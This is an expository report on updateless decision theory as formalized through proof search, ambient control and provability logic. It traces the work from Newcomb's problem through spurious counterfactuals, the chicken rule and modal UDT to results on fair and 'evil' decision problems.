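# Proof-based, ambient and modal updateless decision theory

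## Choosing an action by proving what it would lead to

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a proposal about how an agent should choose when other parts of the world can predict it, copy it or reason about it. Wei Dai posted it in 2009 on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. Between 2010 and 2015, a few of the forum's regulars and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tried to formalize it mathematically. In their models, the agent is a computer program with access to its own source code and that of the world around it. It looks for proofs of what each action leads to and takes the action with the best proved result, hence the name "proof-based" UDT. "Ambient" describes how such an agent influences its world, and "modal" refers to a later version in the logic of provability.

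The models start from an old puzzle about determinism. The agent is a program, A(), that returns a number standing for an action. The universe is a program, U(), that runs A() inside itself and returns a number, the utility, which measures how well things went. Neither program takes any input or uses any randomness, so A() always returns the same action. A sentence such as "if A() returned a different action, U() would return 5" therefore has a mathematically false premise, like 2 + 2 = 5. Yet choosing seems to consist of comparing such sentences. Vladimir Slepnev (2010) put the puzzle in this form in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* and asked how to write an A() that gets high utility from many different U()s without knowing beforehand which one it will face.

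### Newcomb's problem and updateless choice

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A being that has predicted people's choices very accurately offers a player two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the being predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. Whatever the opaque box already contains, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than taking it alone. But players who take only the opaque box nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while those who take both nearly always leave with $1,000.

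In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes because it counts only what an act brings about. Evidential decision theory recommends taking one, because it treats the act as evidence about the prediction. In the 2020 edition of PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 31% of 1,071 respondents favoured one box and 39% favoured two. Among the 48 decision theorists surveyed, 21% favoured one box and 73% favoured two, according to a breakdown on LessWrong, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*. Nearly all the people who developed the theories in this report held the minority view that one box is right, and they wanted a formal agent whose reasoning would lead it to take one box.

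Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) approaches the problem from the position of the decision algorithm. The algorithm has source code S, receives an input X (all its memories and sensory data) and must return some output Y. If S returns Y on input X, every program that calls S with that input receives Y. Another program may call a different subroutine S′ that always gives the same output as S, so choosing the output of S also determines what happens in that program. Dai called these effects the logical consequences of the choice. The predictor in Newcomb's problem can work by running such an S′, in which case choosing one box also determines the prediction.

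Dai's agent is "updateless" because it starts with weights on the possible universe-programs and never revises them, even after seeing something that rules some of them out. Dai's example is counterfactual mugging. A fair coin lands heads, and a reliable predictor asks the agent for $100. Had the coin landed tails, the predictor would have paid the agent $10,000, provided it predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 on heads. An agent that updates on seeing heads keeps its money. Dai's agent compares the two policies across both branches. If it starts with $100 and the predictor is perfect, paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = 5,050 and refusing has an expected value of 100, so it pays. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) formalizes a later version, in which the agent first picks the best complete mapping from inputs to outputs and only then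 looks up the entry for the input it received.

In Dai's UDT, the agent works out the logical consequences of an output by consulting a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which nobody knew how to build. Proof search is the obvious candidate, and the LessWrong Wiki's *Ambient decision theory* defines the ambient version as UDT with first-order logic in place of that subroutine. The simplest proof-based models also leave out observations, so A() takes no input. Policies can be restored by treating a whole policy as the action A() returns.

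### Influencing a program that has no parameters

With small changes of notation, Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem is four lines long. Action 1 is taking only the opaque box, and action 2 is taking both boxes.

```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if A() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if A() == 2 else 0)
```

The first call to A() is the prediction and the second is the actual choice. An ordinary control problem has a variable to adjust, but Vladimir Nesov (2010) pointed out in *Controlling Constant Programs* that this one does not. The two calls are not adjustable either, because one can paste the code of A() into both places, which makes U() a single block of code with a single value.

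Nesov's second example strengthens the point by replacing the first call with A2(), a program that computes the same output as A() but may otherwise be quite different. Someone who looks only for the name A() finds one call, the choice, and takes the prediction as given. Action 2 then always seems to add $1,000, so the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000 in total. Nesov called this mistake explicit dependence bias. Writing the world as a function U(action) makes it worse, because the notation shows only one of the two routes from action to outcome. His remedy was to plug in all the arguments, ignore where they were inserted, and have the agent work out from scratch what depends on it. In the comments under Slepnev's post he gave a more extreme case, in which the universe contains two programs, A1() and A2(), and the agent knows its own code only as A3(). If the agent can prove that both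 are equivalent to A3(), it decides exactly as before, although U() never mentions A3().

U() has only ever had one value, which the agent doesn't change, but the agent doesn't know that value or its own action. Among the many logical facts the agent hasn't worked out, Nesov singled out statements like "A() = 1" because the agent can settle them by acting. Doing so also settles whatever follows from them, anywhere in the universe. Nesov called this ambient control. He wrote that "A priori, the agent is nowhere and everywhere", and part of its job is to find out where its influence lies.

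Not everyone accepted that an agent should act on this kind of dependence. In a similar dispute under Slepnev's later summary, *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), one commenter replied that UDT's own definition of dependence can't settle the question. That seems right, because Nesov's examples show that logical dependence gives the profitable answer in Newcomb's problem, and committed two-boxers never disputed that one-boxers end up richer.

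A month after his first post, Nesov dropped the requirement that the universe be a program. His new version starts with a background theory, such as the axioms of arithmetic or set theory, and adds definitions of two constants, the actual action A and the actual utility U. The definition of U, which Nesov called the agent's preference, can be any collection of axioms. It describes one particular number, and the agent's task is to make that number as large as possible. The problem statement doesn't need to list hypothetical worlds or their utilities, because the agent works these out by proving statements of the form "A = a implies U = u".

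The extra generality matters for a case in Slepnev's list of open problems. One action pays $5 and another pays $10, and either way the agent receives another $1 if anyone ever proves that arithmetic is inconsistent. Slepnev pointed out that this utility is easy to define, but one can't write a program for it that is sure to halt. The second action is plainly better, but an agent that must prove an exact u can't choose between them. Nesov proposed letting the agent act on ranges instead, 5 or 6 for the first action and 10 or 11 for the second.

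### Peano arithmetic and Löb's theorem

The agent proves things in a formal system, usually Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. Programs and proofs are finite strings of symbols, which numbers can encode, so a sentence of PA can be about what a program returns or what PA proves. The notation □φ stands for "PA proves φ", written as a sentence of PA.

A system is consistent if it proves no contradiction and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger condition. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that PA, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. One can therefore add the axiom "PA proves a contradiction" to PA without producing a contradiction, which is an exercise in the logic course *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*. The new axiom is false, so the enlarged system is consistent but not sound.

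By Löb's theorem, PA proves "□φ implies φ" only if it also proves φ. PA therefore doesn't prove the implication for every φ, which would amount to proving that its own proofs are trustworthy. Arbital's *Löb's theorem* describes this as a problem of self-trust.

There is a short informal reason, which *A Proof of Löb’s Theorem using Computability Theory* takes as its route:

1. Suppose PA proves "□φ implies φ". Turned around, this means that from not-φ it follows that PA doesn't prove φ.
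2. Now add not-φ to PA as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that PA doesn't prove φ.
3. But "PA doesn't prove φ" amounts to "PA plus not-φ is consistent". So the enlarged system proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system of this kind can do that. So not-φ contradicts PA, which means that PA proves φ.

Löb's theorem has odd effects on programs that act on proofs about themselves. In an earlier post, *AI cooperation in practice* (2010), Slepnev described a program that checks every proof up to some enormous length. If it finds a proof that it returns 1, it returns 1, and otherwise it returns 0. The program returns 1, though several readers guessed 0 because it seems to wait for its own output. Let φ be the statement that the program returns 1. PA can prove that if a proof of φ exists, the program finds it and returns 1. This has the form "□φ implies φ",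 so by Löb's theorem φ is provable, and the program returns 1. This argument ignores the length limit, which Slepnev handled in a more careful version. He used the same idea to get two different programs to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, each by looking for a proof that their outputs match.

### Slepnev's agent

The agent of August 2010 applies proof search to choice in general:

1. Go through all proofs in PA up to a fixed maximum length.
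2. Whenever a proof ends in a statement of the form "A() = a implies U() = u", record the pair (a, u).
3. When the search is over, find the pair with the largest u and return its a.

The program always halts, because it searches only the finitely many proofs below the limit and never runs U() or itself. If it finds no suitable proof, it can return a default action.

In Newcomb's problem, two short proofs are enough. The first assumes A() = 1, so box2 is 1,000,000, nothing is added to it, and U() = 1,000,000. The second assumes A() = 2, so box2 is 0, the transparent box adds 1,000, and U() = 1,000. Neither proof requires analyzing the code of A(). The agent compares the two numbers and returns 1.

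One commenter proposed replacing A() with the constants 1, 2 and so on, running U() each time, and picking the best. This simpler method works just as well on this code, and Slepnev admitted that his own adds little there. The two methods differ on Nesov's A2(). Replacing the calls to A() does not change the prediction, but a proof search can discover that A2() and A() return the same value.

The second implication is strange because the agent returns 1, which makes "A() = 2" false, and in ordinary logic a false statement implies everything. So "A() = 2 implies U() = 1,000,000,000" is as true as the version with 1,000. Why doesn't the agent find a proof of that and return 2 to get the billion?

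If the agent found a proof that A() is not 2, with some room left under the length limit, it could prove "A() = 2 implies U() = 1,000,000,000" in another line or two. It would then return 2, because a billion is more than a million. But PA can prove what any halting program returns by tracing its run step by step, so PA would also prove A() = 2 and be inconsistent. If PA is consistent, then, the agent cannot find such a proof. The same reasoning rules out proofs that the rejected action leads to two different utilities, because together they would prove that the agent doesn't take that action.

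PA does prove that A() = 1, because the trace of the agent's whole run is a proof. But the run includes the entire search, so the trace is too long for the search to reach. A reader asked why the agent couldn't find a shorter proof by repeating the argument of the previous paragraph, then realized that the argument assumes PA is consistent, which PA can't prove.

When the agent takes an action, it makes the premise of that action's implication true. If PA is sound, U() then returns the u stated in the implication. Slepnev concluded that a deterministic program with perfect access to its own code can still have a workable notion of what it "could" do.

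The method covers counterfactuals about oneself, and Slepnev wrote that an agent using it to reason about a different agent "will fail miserably". It also assumes that U() depends only on what A() returns. If U() can also depend on the agent's code or the number of processor cycles it uses, it can be written to punish any algorithm. Slepnev thought that even slightly unequal payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma between two such agents would break the reasoning. When a commenter doubted that anyone could run the search even on the toy Newcomb problem, he agreed that it was all "completely impractical". He suggested that a more realistic agent might accept proofs from outside, for instance by reading books on game theory.

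The first comment under the post raised a deeper difficulty. Suppose the agent proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 5" and "A() = 2 implies U() = 1,000". It returns 2 and gets 1,000. Slepnev's argument covers only the action taken, so it doesn't show that the agent would have got 5 by returning 1. The first implication is true simply because its premise is false.

The commenter showed how an agent that relies on probabilities instead of proofs could go wrong. Let U() return 1,000 if A() = 1 and 5 otherwise. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that action 1 implies a utility of 1 and that action 2 implies a utility of 5. It returns 2 and gets 5 instead of 1,000, even though both statements it relied on turn out to be true. So it isn't enough to score the agent's beliefs by whether they are true.

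The commenter expected pure proof search to avoid this trouble, except in worlds so complicated that the proofs become too long. That was too optimistic, because an agent that provably doesn't take a good action can prove that the action would have low utility. This is called a spurious counterfactual. Later versions of the agent blocked such proofs with a "chicken rule", which made the agent immediately take any action it proved it wouldn't take.

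## Misleading proofs and the rule that blocks them

### The 5-and-10 problem

An agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. Call the actions a5 and a10. Then U() returns 5 if A() = a5 and 10 if A() = a10. The problem contains no predictor and no copy of the agent, yet some proof-based agents take the $5.

Whether they do depends on how they search. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, studied an agent that has a list of possible utilities for each action. It goes down the list, checking for each u whether PA proves "A() = a implies U() = u", and stores the first u that passes. After doing this for every action, it takes the one with the highest stored utility. Suppose the list for a5 begins with 5 and the list for a10 begins with 0. The trouble then arises as follows:

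1. Suppose PA proves A() ≠ a10.
2. Then PA also proves "A() = a10 implies U() = 0", because a false premise implies anything. The list for a10 begins with 0, so the agent stores 0 for a10.
3. PA proves "A() = a5 implies U() = 5" from the code of U() alone. The list for a5 begins with 5, so the agent stores 5 for a5.
4. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes a5, and so A() ≠ a10.
5. Steps 1 to 4 use only the code of the agent and the universe, so one can carry them out within PA. PA therefore proves "□(A() ≠ a10) implies A() ≠ a10".
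6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A() ≠ a10. The supposition in step 1 is therefore true, and the agent stores 0 for a10 and takes the $5.

PA also proves that a10 leads to 10, but the agent stops at 0 before reaching that result in the list. The agent hasn't relied on anything false. "A() = a10 implies U() = 0" is true because the agent takes a5, and the agent takes a5 because PA proves that implication.

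Step 5 works only because the search order is simple enough for PA to prove what the agent will find first. Slepnev's 2010 agent was instead safe because it chose the action with the highest utility it could prove, so a spurious proof could only have made an action look better.

The problem is now usually presented with a slightly different agent, described in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019). This agent looks for a single proof that taking the $5 leads to x and taking the $10 leads to y, with x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10 by default. Surprisingly, an agent that searches long enough always finds such a proof, because PA proves, by a similar use of Löb's theorem, that taking the $5 leads to 5 and taking the $10 leads to 0. Searching longer doesn't correct the error, and an agent that gave up early would have got the $10.

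### A valid proof from a hostile source

Benja Fallenstein, later a MIRI researcher, first pointed out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT. Slepnev gave a formal example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), after Nesov and another forum member asked for one. His agent receives a proof from outside and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is at least as good as any alternative, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it solves the problem itself. The agent gets 5 for action 1 and 10 for any other action.

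The proof comes from a program Q(), which searches for a proof of the statement X, "if the agent takes action 1 the utility is 5, and if it doesn't the utility is at most 5." If X has a proof, Q() finds it and gives it to the agent, which accepts it and takes action 1. The utility is then 5, and the second half of X holds because its premise is false. So if X is provable, X is true. PA can prove this implication, so X is provable by Löb's theorem. The agent therefore takes action 1 and gets 5 instead of 10.

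In 2010 Slepnev suggested that a practical agent might take its proofs from books on game theory. The new example shows that checking such proofs for validity would not be enough, because whoever selects which valid proofs the agent sees can steer its decision.

Slepnev warned that the same thing can happen by accident. Suppose U() runs a long, irrelevant computation before it returns the 10. The natural proof that action 2 is best becomes longer because it has to cover this computation. The spurious proof for action 1 stays about as short because it doesn't have to cover the branch that returns 10. A designer might innocently have the agent start with the actions that are likely to have short proofs, and the agent could then find the spurious proof first. If the long branch returned 0 instead of 10, the agent might choose the right action, but only because of the spurious proof.

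### Playing chicken with the universe

Slepnev had already published an agent that is immune to such proofs, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). It has a provability oracle, an idealized device that always answers correctly whether PA proves a given statement. The agent works in three steps:

1. If PA proves A() ≠ a for some action a, return a at once.
2. Otherwise, find for every action a a utility u such that PA proves "A() = a implies U() = u". If some action has no such u, stop with an error.
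3. Return the action with the highest u.

Step 1 is the chicken rule. If the agent found a proof that it doesn't return a, it would return a, making the proved statement false. So if PA is sound, no such proof exists and the agent always goes on to step 2.

Slepnev used two lemmas to show that this agent takes one box (action 1) in Newcomb's problem. According to Lemma 1, PA proves from the code of U() alone that action 1 leads to 1,000,000 and action 2 to 1,000. According to Lemma 2, PA proves no other utility for either action. Suppose PA also proved that action 1 leads to 42. Since U() cannot return both 42 and 1,000,000, PA would prove A() ≠ 1. The chicken rule would make the agent return 1, so PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, the agent finds exactly the two utilities in Lemma 1 and takes one box.

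Slepnev first wrote that such a proof would make the formal system inconsistent, then changed this to "unsound" after a reader corrected him. He also agreed with a commenter that the system cannot prove Lemma 2. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so if PA proved that it fails to prove some statement, PA would also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

Nesov recalled in the comments that he had found the rule that April, in the form "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". When Slepnev posted a thought experiment with an oracle a few days before the 2011 post, Nesov pointed out that the rule gave a much nicer result there. Slepnev confirmed this account. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov 2012) compares the rule to the standard proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it halts.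 In that proof, a program works out what the supposed predictor concludes about it and then does the opposite.

### What the oracle adds

The 2010 agent needed a maximum proof length in its code. Slepnev called this a "magic constant" because nothing in U() determines what it should be. Removing the limit doesn't help, since the agent must still stop searching at some point and may stop at a spurious proof. The oracle covers proofs of every length, and the chicken rule ensures that PA proves at most one utility for each action. "Optimal" then has a clear meaning relative to PA, namely that the agent takes any action PA proves to be the best. PA can trace the run of the length-limited agent, but not calls to an oracle.

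Nesov also worked out a version of the rule for ordinary programs. Suppose the natural proofs, such as the two in Lemma 1, have length at most L. If the agent found a proof, also of length at most L, that action 1 leads to 0, joining it to the natural proof would give a proof of A() ≠ 1 only a little longer than 2L. So the agent first checks all proofs up to that length and does the opposite of anything they prove about its action. If PA is sound, the agent finds no such proof, so there is no short spurious proof either.

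This method requires knowing L in advance. A commenter objected that the length of the check is part of the agent's code, so a longer check could make proofs about the agent longer and raise L. Nesov agreed that this could happen and that the method needs an upper bound on L that still holds after the check is extended. This difficulty doesn't arise in Newcomb's problem, because the natural proofs don't depend on the internals of A().

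Slepnev's result extends easily to the symmetric prisoner's dilemma, where both players run the same program and have the same payoffs. With unequal payoffs, PA may prove no utility for some actions, and the agent then stops with an error at step 2. One reader proposed giving such actions a utility of 0. Slepnev agreed that this would work as a program but was reluctant to call the result optimal.

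### Which search orders are safe

Benson-Tilsen asked how an agent behaves if it has an oracle and a simple, known search order but no chicken rule. He assumed that utility depends only on the action taken and that PA proves the true utility of each action. Here uᵢ is the true utility of action aᵢ, and fᵢ is the first utility on its list.

The agent always stores either uᵢ or fᵢ. If it stored any other value, PA would prove two different utilities for aᵢ and therefore prove that the agent doesn't take aᵢ. But then PA would prove every implication that starts from aᵢ, including the one with fᵢ, and the agent would have stopped at that one.

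One action dominates another if its true utility and its first-checked utility are both higher than the other's first-checked utility. An action is safe if it dominates every action with a higher true utility, and no action with a lower true utility dominates it. Benson-Tilsen proved that, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, there is always exactly one safe action and the agent takes it. So the rest of each list doesn't affect which action the agent takes.

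In the 5-and-10 problem above, a5's true utility and first-checked utility are both 5, which is higher than a10's first-checked utility of 0. So a5 dominates a10 and is the safe action, which agrees with the Löbian argument. If the agent instead checks 0 first for a5 and 10 first for a10, then a10 is safe and the agent gets the $10. But by the same Löbian argument, PA now proves A() ≠ a5, so the agent stores a spurious 0 for a5. It makes the right choice partly because of a misleading proof, as in Slepnev's last variation.

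An agent that doesn't know the true utilities beforehand can't rely on such luck. Benson-Tilsen showed that a search guarantees the best result for any true utilities if and only if every list begins with the highest possible utility, or with a symbol for infinity that counts as higher than any number. If one action's list begins lower, another action may have a true utility above that starting value. If the other action's list begins at or above the same value, that action dominates, and the agent will never take the first action, however good it is. When both lists in the 5-and-10 problem begin with 10, a proof of A() ≠ a10 could only lead the agent to store the correct value for a10, which is 10.

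Starting at the top is therefore a form of the chicken rule, since proving that the agent won't take an action makes that action look as good as possible. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) builds this rule into its version of proof-based UDT, which goes through the outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action it finds that provably leads to the outcome being considered. Suppose the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Its payoffs are 3 for exploiting the copy, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. The agent looks for an action that provably yields 3 and finds none, because the copy always does the same as the agent. It then looks for an action that provably yields 2, finds that cooperating does, and cooperates.

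The protection covers only an agent's reasoning about itself. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, the actions High, Med and Low pay 3, 2 and 1, and the algorithm has to find the best action for a trivial program that always returns Low. It may check Med before High. PA proves that the program doesn't return Med, so it also proves that returning Med would pay 3, and the algorithm wrongly picks Med. The trivial program can't contradict the proof by returning Med. Soares and Fallenstein found this failure troubling and doubted that logical implication is the right way to formalize counterpossibles, which are conditionals with logically impossible premises.

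### Objections to the rule

Benson-Tilsen thought the rule unattractive because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. His theorem is a partial answer, since it shows that agents of the kind he studied can't be sure of the best result without something like the rule. The loss is also limited, because the agent can still prove what follows if it takes a given action, even though it can't prove which action it will take. Nesov pointed out that proofs of this kind are all it needs to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where the useful statement is "if I cooperate, the other player cooperates".

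He also left open whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. If PA is sound, the rule never fires, so deleting it may look harmless. Its only benefit is that it prevents some proofs in PA. An agent would have to understand this to keep the rule for the right reason, but the argument depends on PA's soundness, which an agent that reasons only in PA can't establish. An agent that searches from the top down has no separate rule to delete, but it could still reorder its lists.

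Probabilities cause more serious trouble, because a realistic agent has to act under uncertainty. Such an agent would naturally judge an action by its expected utility given that the agent takes it. As Demski and Garrabrant note, this calculation divides zero by zero if the agent is certain that it won't take the action. The obvious counterpart of the chicken rule is to immediately take any action with probability 0. Benson-Tilsen doubted that this would be enough, because in the framework that Paul Christiano and others had developed for assigning probabilities to logical statements, the rule might only raise the probability of such actions from 0 to an infinitely small number.

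A commenter under Slepnev's 2011 post suggested adding a small chance that a program acting at random replaces the agent, so that every action has some probability. Slepnev replied that this works in Newcomb's problem if the predicted agent and the choosing agent are always replaced together, but probably not if they are replaced independently. With independent replacement, a random decision to take both boxes is no evidence about the prediction, so taking both seems to add $1,000. Joint replacement would solve this, but Slepnev thought it unrealistic for two separate players in a prisoner's dilemma.

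### Are genuine counterfactuals easier to prove?

All these repairs help the agent avoid spurious counterfactuals without saying what makes a counterfactual spurious. A reader commenting on Slepnev's 2011 post proposed a criterion based on proof length. Such a criterion looks promising because "if I take the $10, I get $10" follows in a line or two from the code of U(), while a proof of "if I take the $10, I get nothing" has to go through the agent's own reasoning. Slepnev answered that he could defeat the criterion by altering the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

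Scott Garrabrant later put forward a more careful version, which came out of a MIRI workshop. Suppose "φ implies ψ" has a much shorter proof than "φ implies not-ψ", or the latter has no proof at all. Garrabrant conjectured that ψ is then what would really happen if φ were true. The participants nicknamed this the "trolljecture". Sam Eisenstat refuted it in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* with a variant of the 5-and-10 problem, which looks like this in slightly altered notation:

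```
def U():
    if A() == 2: return 5
    return 10 if consistent(PA) else 0

def A():
    return 1 if provable("A() = 1 implies U() = 10") else 2
```

PA is in fact consistent, so action 1 would intuitively pay 10. But PA proves that it would pay 0:

1. Working within PA, suppose that A() = 1 and U() is not 0. Then PA is consistent, since otherwise U() would be 0.
2. The agent returns 1 only if its search succeeds, so PA proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 10". PA can also verify that the search succeeds, so it proves A() = 1 and hence U() = 10.
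3. Since PA is consistent, it doesn't also prove "A() = 1 implies U() = 0". This means that one can add the supposition in step 1 to PA without producing a contradiction.
4. So PA together with that supposition proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do this. The supposition therefore contradicts PA, and PA proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 0".

PA does not prove the opposite implication, because PA cannot prove its own consistency. If PA were inconsistent, the search would trivially succeed, and the agent would return 1 and get 0. The conjecture therefore implies that if the agent had taken action 1, it would have got 0 and arithmetic would have been inconsistent. In reality, the agent takes action 2 and gets 5.

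To address the possible objection that the comparison is unfair because one of the two proofs doesn't exist, Eisenstat sketched a version in which the agent searches only for proofs up to some maximum length. Both implications then have proofs. The misleading proof stays short, with a length that grows only with the logarithm of the limit, while any proof of the sensible implication is longer than the limit.

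Eisenstat traced the error to step 2, which reasons backwards from the agent's action to the success of the search that caused it. The step is logically valid, but people don't normally reason this way about what would happen if they acted differently. Causal models represent a different action by cutting its links to its causes and following only its effects. Eisenstat concluded that logic did not yet have a good equivalent of this operation.

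His original version of the example used an agent with the chicken rule, and PA proved the same kind of wrong counterfactual. This doesn't conflict with Benson-Tilsen's theorem, which assumes that PA proves the true utility of every action. Here the true utility of action 1 depends on the consistency of PA, which PA can't prove.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* describes an attempt to save the conjecture by adding the facts one cares about as axioms. In Eisenstat's example, these facts are that PA is consistent and that A() = 1. Adding both makes the system inconsistent, so every statement has a proof, but some proofs are much shorter than others. U() = 10 follows almost immediately from the code, whereas proving U() = 0 seems to require proving Gödel's theorem. The revised test therefore gives the intuitive answer here, but Eisenstat found a counterexample to it as well.

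## Updateless decision theory in provability logic

The arguments about spurious proofs use very little of arithmetic beyond a few general facts about □, such as Löb's theorem. In 2014, Slepnev rewrote his oracle-based agent in provability logic, which keeps only those facts. Benja Fallenstein and others at MIRI then used this version to work out how well such an agent can do.

### Formulas that refer to themselves

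Provability logic is also known as GL, for Gödel and Löb. Its formulas combine variables with "and", "or", "not" (¬), "implies" (→), "if and only if" (↔) and □. The symbol ⊤ stands for a trivially true statement and ⊥ for a contradiction, so □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent and ¬□⊥ that it is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives two axioms beyond those of ordinary logic:

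- □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ): if PA proves an implication and its premise, it proves the conclusion.
- □(□φ → φ) → □φ: this is Löb's theorem, written as a formula.

GL also has the rule that if it proves φ, it proves □φ. GL has no way to express facts about particular numbers, but it captures everything PA can prove about provability in this limited language. *A primer on provability logic* explains that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence that results from replacing the variables with sentences of arithmetic. A computer can decide whether GL proves a given formula, which no program can do for PA.

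An agent that reasons about itself becomes a formula defined in terms of itself. Such a definition may have no solution, as with p ↔ ¬p, or may fail to single one out, as with p ↔ p, which every statement satisfies. De Jongh and Sambin independently proved in 1975 that neither problem arises if p occurs only inside □. There is then always a solution that doesn't contain p, called a fixed point, and GL proves that all solutions are equivalent. For example, p ↔ ¬□p describes a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and its solution is ¬□⊥, the consistency of PA. The solution of p ↔ □p is ⊤, so Slepnev's 2010 program, which looks for a proof that it returns 1, does return 1.

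*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano et al., 2014) used these results to study programs that read each other's code before playing. FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it. By Löb's theorem, two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against a program that always cooperates.

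### The smallest agent

Slepnev's simplest agent either acts or doesn't. Let A be the statement that it acts and O the outcome it wants. The agent acts exactly if PA proves that acting implies the outcome:

A ↔ □(A → O)

O can be fixed in advance or depend on A. Slepnev worked through four cases:

| O | Solution for A | Does the agent act? | Does O hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⊤ | ⊤ | yes | yes |
| ⊥ | □⊥ | no | no |
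| A | ⊤ | yes | yes |
| ¬A | □⊥ | no | yes |

If O is A, the agent needs a proof of "A implies A", which is trivial, so it acts. If O is ¬A, it needs a proof of "A implies ¬A", which is equivalent to ¬A. The equation becomes A ↔ □¬A, and □⊥ solves it. Substituting □⊥ for A on the right gives □¬□⊥, "PA proves its own consistency". By Gödel's theorem, this is true only if PA is inconsistent, so it is equivalent to □⊥. Since PA is consistent, the agent doesn't act, so O is true, as the agent wants. The agent fails only when O is false whatever it does.

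*From halting oracles to modal logic* shows how such a formula can describe a program. Suppose U() returns 10 if the agent takes action 1 and 5 otherwise. The agent uses its oracle to check whether PA proves that action 1 leads to 10, and if so takes action 1. From the code alone, PA can prove that this agent takes action 1 exactly if □("A() = 1" → "U() = 10"), and that U() = 10 exactly if A() = 1. This is the third row of the table, so the agent takes action 1. Because the solution is unique, no other detail of the program can change the result. The program needs an oracle to run, but an ordinary computer can work out its action by solving the formula.

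### Searching from the best outcome down

With more actions and outcomes, Slepnev's agent again takes the action with the best provable outcome. Fallenstein described an equivalent procedure, now known as modal UDT:

1. Go through the outcomes from best to worst.
2. For each outcome, go through the actions in a fixed order. If PA proves that taking an action implies the outcome, take that action and stop.
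3. If the search finds no proof for any outcome, take a default action.

The search has no separate chicken rule because starting from the best outcome has the same effect, as in the searches Benson-Tilsen studied. If PA proves that the agent won't take some action, PA also proves that the action leads to the best outcome, so the search stops at that outcome. If PA is sound, the agent actually achieves that outcome.

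So PA can prove that modal UDT won't take an action only if the agent gets the best outcome anyway. *Third-person counterfactuals* points out that PA can sometimes prove this, unlike with the explicit chicken rule. Suppose action 1 leads to the best outcome and action 2 to the second-best. The agent immediately finds the proof for action 1. PA can prove that the agent takes action 1, and hence that it doesn't take action 2. PA can then also prove the spurious statement that action 2 leads to the best outcome, but this does no harm.

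### Fair problems and evil problems

To ask whether modal UDT is the best possible decision theory, one needs exact definitions of a decision theory and a decision problem. Fallenstein wrote Aᵢ for the statement that the agent takes action i, and Uⱼ for the statement that the j-th best outcome occurs. It must be provable that exactly one A and exactly one U are true.

A decision problem is a universe with a slot for an agent, so it defines the Us in terms of the As. A decision theory is an agent with a slot for a universe, so it defines the As in terms of the Us, but it may refer to the Us only inside □. A universe can run the agent to compute its action, but an agent that ran the universe would start an infinite regress, so it must reason about the universe through proofs. With this restriction, every theory has exactly one action and one outcome on every problem, by the fixed-point theorem.

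In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent, if action 1 is taking one box, then U₁ is A₁ and U₂ is A₂. These are the same formulas as in an ordinary choice between $1,000,000 and $1,000, so modal UDT takes one box.

A problem is extensional if the outcome depends only on which action the agent takes. It is provably extensional if GL proves that any two agents with the same action get the same outcome. Every problem that refers to the agent's action only outside □ is provably extensional. If a problem refers to the action inside □, two agents can take the same action and get different outcomes. For example, suppose one agent acts unconditionally and another acts if PA is consistent. Both act, but PA can prove this only about the first, so if the reward is for provably acting, only the first agent gets it.

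Provable extensionality is a natural definition of fairness, since it excludes problems that reward or punish an agent for how it decides. Even so, no theory is best on every provably extensional problem. A LessWrong user called drnickbone had argued this informally, and Fallenstein turned the argument into mathematics. For any theory T with at least two actions, there is an "evil" problem that works as follows:

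1. Find out what T does on this very problem, and call its action b.
2. If the player's action a differs from b, give the player the best outcome. In formulas, U₁ is ¬(a ↔ b).
3. If it is the same, give the player the second-best outcome. U₂ is (a ↔ b).

Step 1 is circular, but T refers to the universe only inside □, so the fixed-point theorem provides a solution. The player's action a occurs only outside □, which makes the problem provably extensional. T gets the second-best outcome, while a theory that always takes some other action gets the best.

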